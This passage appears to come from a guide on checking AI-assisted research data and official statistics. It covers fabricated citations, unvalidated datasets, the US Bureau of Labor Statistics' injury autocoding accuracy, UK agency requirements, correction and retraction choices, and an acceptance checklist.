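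Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, from the University of Eastern Finland, the institution of one of Topaz's colleagues. The other 1.6%, or about 45 papers, had been corrected or retracted, but Rock-Torcivia reports that none of the retractions was for invented references and none of the corrections dealt with them. In many cases the publisher may not have known about the invented references, so the 98.4% figure is better evidence of poor detection than of unwillingness to act. Some of the invented references have spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform medical care.

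Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers already published. They also want indexing services to attach a warning to affected papers. These steps would take little effort and would stop most fabricated references. They would not catch a real reference that fails to support the claim it is cited for, because someone has to read the source to notice that.

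### Archives and shared datasets

A reference archive has to separate measurements from computer predictions. The Protein Data Bank has done this since 2006 by accepting only structures determined by experiment. Predicted structures go to separate collections, such as ModelArchive and the AlphaFold database. The Protein Data Bank also compares each new structure with the experimental data and known chemistry, and publishes a report on how well it matches them.

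Other archives separate observation from software inference less clearly. The international gene-sequence archives hold sequences that laboratories measured, but software supplied many of the notes on what each gene does. Submitters can mark a note as based on experiment or on inference. GBIF, which combines species records from around the world, has a field that distinguishes human observations, machine observations and museum specimens, but this field describes how the animal or plant was recorded, not who identified it. The nature-recording site iNaturalist sends GBIF its "research-grade" observations, which need at least two people to agree on the species, but both may have accepted the same suggestion from the site's image-recognition model.

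Other platforms accept data without this kind of review, including Kaggle, a website where anyone can share datasets, code and models. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, describes a collection of children's photographs that a developer had gathered from autism-related websites for training a model to detect autism from a photograph. Nobody had verified the images, so users could not tell whether a child's label matched a diagnosis.

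Researchers downloaded the photographs and trained their own models on them. The problem emerged only when a reviewer questioned the data at the publication stage. By December 2025, an estimated 90 or more published papers had used the dataset. Dominy cites a report in *The Transmitter* that Springer Nature retracted or removed nearly 40 publications. *JMIR Formative Research* issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that a paper may be unreliable.

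Testing a model's accuracy could not have exposed the fault, because the test labels came from the same unverified collection as the training labels. If the two groups of photographs differed in lighting or framing, a model could score well by learning those differences. A gold sample would not have been possible either, because it would have required a medical record for each child.

Dominy outlines a stricter system in which an independent service certifies datasets, an accredited registry stores them with blockchain protection, and journals ask for a certificate. Certification addresses the problem directly. The blockchain adds little, because like a hash it shows only that nobody has changed the data, and these photographs were already unreliable when the developer uploaded them. Validation is also expensive. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, which Dominy presents as a good example,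 employs full-time staff for it. Journals could start more cheaply by asking authors who labelled any dataset they reuse, and on what evidence.

### How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics codes injuries

A statistical agency usually both produces its data and decides whether to release them, so it has to check its own work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a yearly survey in which employers describe workplace injuries in a few lines. In one example, a nurse strained her back trying to catch a patient who slipped while the nurse was helping her into a wheelchair. The agency assigns each description up to six codes, for the occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and sometimes a secondary source.

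Until 2014, people assigned all the codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then trained a model on descriptions that staff had already coded, according to its page about the system. The model gives each possible code a probability, and the agency uses the most likely one if its probability is above a set threshold. Otherwise, a person chooses the code. The first models were simple statistical ones, but the agency switched to neural networks in 2018, and since about 2021 it has used an existing language model that it adapted to the task.

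The best published test of accuracy is in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017). Measure, an economist at the agency, took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011. Three experts in different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or consulting one another, and national experts settled the disagreements. Measure then compared the resulting codes with the original manual codes, which had already passed automatic checks and state and national review, and with codes assigned by a new neural network.

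| Code | Manual process, correct | Neural network, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The network made an average of 39% fewer errors than the manual process. It was still wrong about the event in three cases out of ten, partly because the categories are hard to apply. For example, the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, so the job title "firefighter/paramedic" could fit either. The experts agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Many published tables use broader groups, for which the network got 86.7% of events right.

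Both the network and the manual process did poorly on rare codes. Measure also calculated a score from 0 to 100 that gives every code equal weight, however rare. For events, the network scored 44.4 and the manual process 32.2. Users who study an unusual kind of accident should therefore expect more errors than the table shows.

This test is good evidence for automatic coding because it compares the model with the agency's whole manual process, on cases that experts recoded without seeing either result. But the agency has since replaced both the model and the injury classification, so these percentages don't apply to the current system.

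The probability threshold for keeping the model's code needs the same kind of test. Average human accuracy can mislead here, because people do worse than average on unclear cases. For example, if the model gives a code a probability of 60%, comparing that with the averages would suggest keeping the code for an event, where the manual process was 52.4% accurate, but asking a person about a body part, where it was 84.4% accurate. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes trying every threshold on the expert-coded sample and choosing the one that gives the best mixture of human and automatic codes.

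The share of codes assigned automatically rose from 26% of occupation codes in 2014 to about 85% of all codes in 2019 and 92% in 2021 and 2022. In a statement supporting its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the share then fell to 81% for 2023, when a new injury classification took effect, and was averaging 84% for 2024. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* supports the new classification as the cause of the drop. Between 2022 and 2023, the share for the nature of the injury fell from 95% to 72%, while the share for occupation, which has its own classification, rose from 83% to 89%. These figures measure how often the model's confidence was high enough for a code to be assigned automatically, so a higher share doesn't by itself mean more accurate codes.

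For 2020, the agency also had staff, rather than the model, code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the model's training data included no such injuries. The agency added those cases to the training data before using the model to code new ones.

In its handbook chapter, also called *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the agency instructs staff to review and validate every automatic code. If 92% of codes were automatic, 250,000 cases with six codes each would leave nearly 1.4 million to review, or about 3,800 hours of work at ten seconds per code. The reviewers see the model's answer, which makes automation bias likely. If they pass a wrong code, it may enter the training data and cause the next model to repeat the mistake. Measure advises holding back a sample of new cases and continuing to reassess the model, which guards against this better, provided the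 people who code the sample can't see the model's answers.

The agency has also considered showing coders suggested codes, and Kaplan's *Note to Reviewer* sought approval to study this. Another concern is that the language model may have inherited bias. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, points out that the model's original training text included unfiltered material from the internet, and lists measuring any such bias as future work.

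### What other agencies require

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) explains that British producers of statistics must apply the Code of Practice for Statistics to AI as they would to any other method. The regulator is updating its guidance on statistical models to make this clear, including the need for human oversight and someone accountable for the output. It checks compliance through its assessments, but reports that nobody has an overall view of how much AI the statistical system uses. Current use appears limited and consists mainly of research, testing and administrative work.

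The Office for National Statistics is testing *Survey Assist*, which uses a language model to assign industry codes to survey answers. If someone gives their industry as "school", the model asks what kind of school and then chooses a code. During testing, staff check the codes by hand. If the tests succeed, the office plans to let the tool run automatically because there would be too many answers to review. It would then test the tool on a fixed set of expert-coded answers, both regularly and whenever Google updates the underlying model. It also expects to flag codes that resulted from follow-up questions.

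The fixed set is useful for noticing when a new model behaves differently, but it can't measure how well the tool handles occupations that didn't exist when the experts coded the answers. The office could cover that gap by drawing a fresh sample of recent answers each year and having people code them without seeing the tool's choices. The flag would be valuable if an error were found later, because the office can't ask respondents again.

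The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses trained language models to collect public information for its statistics. In its statement of compliance with the code, DSIT requires a senior statistician to sign off every release. This makes the statistician accountable, but they can judge the data only if they see the results of the checks. The Living Library's *Responsible AI for Official Statistics Framework* describes a United Nations group's guidance on fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, which includes practical advice and examples for agencies.

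### Correcting a released dataset

The UK code also covers errors that reach publication. DSIT's corrections policy quotes the code as requiring producers to release corrections "transparently and as soon as possible" and to be clear about the nature and scale of the change. Correcting errors in AI-written code this way takes several steps.

In the earlier example of a temperature dataset, 14 of the 300 stations report in Fahrenheit. In March, an agent tidies the cleaning code so that it treats 99.9 as a missing-value code at every station. At the Fahrenheit stations, 99.9 is a real reading of 37.7 °C, so the program now deletes valid readings from hot days. A user notices the error in September, after two releases.

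1. **Warn users at once.** The team puts a notice on the download page, even before it knows the full extent of the fault.
2. **Find the affected entries.** The commit history shows when the rule changed and which releases used it. The team runs the faulty and corrected code on the same raw data and compares every entry. Suppose this reveals 60 deleted readings, 55 wrong monthly means and three months that became blank because they fell below 25 readings.
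3. **Release a new version.** It gets its own number and a description of the change. The old version stays available with a warning, because people need it to reproduce earlier results.
4. **Mark the entries.** Each corrected value gets a flag. If the team can't recover a value, it withdraws the value and gives a reason, so that users don't mistake the gap for a failed sensor.
5. **Notify users.** The team contacts registered users, the authors of papers that cite the dataset, and archives that hold copies.
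6. **Rerun the results that depend on it.** The team starts with its own trends and publishes the old and new figures side by side.

The description in step 3 should give the direction of the error as well as the number of entries. If 30 readings average 30.0 °C and the program deletes one of 37.7 °C, the mean falls to about 29.7 °C. All the errors lower the mean and occur only in hot months, so even 55 wrong values could matter to someone studying heatwaves.

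Step 2 is harder when a model has supplied the values, because the team can't identify the wrong ones by comparing two programs. The log shows which entries came from the faulty model or prompt. The team treats all of these as doubtful until it has extracted them again or measured their error rate with a new gold sample. Without a log, the team has to suspect every AI-supplied value in the dataset.

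### Correction or retraction

A journal can correct an error and keep the paper in the record, or retract the paper to warn readers not to rely on it. Moseley (2024) argues in *In the AI science boom, beware* that the choice should depend partly on whether the authors shared their data and code. His group examined machine-learning papers that predicted the metabolic pathways to which molecules belong. More than 1,700 of the 6,648 entries in a shared dataset were duplicates, so some molecules appeared in both the training and test data. When the group removed the duplicates and reran the published methods, a common measure of accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

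Two of the three teams that used this dataset had shared everything needed to find the fault. Moseley would let such teams publish a correction, and would retract papers with badly flawed results and little or no support for reproducing them. Otherwise, authors who hide their code would be safer than those who share it. He also points out that until it is corrected, an inflated score may lead other researchers to abandon a better method that appears to perform worse.

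Openness is a good reason to be lenient with authors, but readers mainly need to know whether the conclusion still holds. Shared data often helps them find out, because somebody can rerun the analysis. But Chang's conclusions depended on structures with the wrong handedness, so his papers would have needed retracting even if he had published every line of code.

| Situation | Suitable action |
|---|---|
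| The team can repair the error, and the main conclusion holds | Correction, with the old and new results |
| The team can repair the error, but the main conclusion changes | Retraction, and a new paper if the corrected result is worth publishing |
| Nobody can establish the right values, as with the autism photographs | Retraction of papers that depend on them, and withdrawal of the dataset |
| An investigation is still under way | Expression of concern |
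| A few references are invented, but real evidence supports the claims | Correction that names the invented references |
| Invented references carry an essential part of the argument | Retraction |

Withdrawing a whole dataset is seldom the best choice. Removing 300 stations because of 60 deleted readings would harm users more than the error did. Retraction also works only if people hear about it, and copies of the data on other websites may carry no warning.

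### A checklist for acceptance

An editor, curator or senior statistician can ask for the following evidence. A missing item is a reason to ask the authors about it when the work is an ordinary paper, and to delay the release when the work is an official dataset to which the item applies.

| Item | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Which AI system did which task, and who checked the result |
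| Specification | The quantity, units, missing-value codes and tolerances, in a document written before the code |
| Raw data | Unchanged originals, with hashes that the agent could not edit |
| Record counts | Rows and distinct identifiers before and after each step, with an expected total from another source |
| Known answers | Results worked out by hand and hidden from the agent |
| Strength of the tests | A few deliberate breaks in the code, each of which made a test fail |
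| Sources | A page, line or query for every AI-supplied value |
| Gold sample | The error rate and its 95% range, separate rates for rare classes, and an acceptance rule set in advance |
| Totals from AI labels | A correction based on human labels, with its margin of error |
| Second look | Human review or an independent implementation for the main results |
| Reused material | Proof that every cited work exists, and the origin of the labels in every borrowed dataset |
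| Status of entries | A field that separates measured, predicted and filled-in values |
| Plan for errors | Version numbers, a contact, and a log that links each entry to the code and model behind it |
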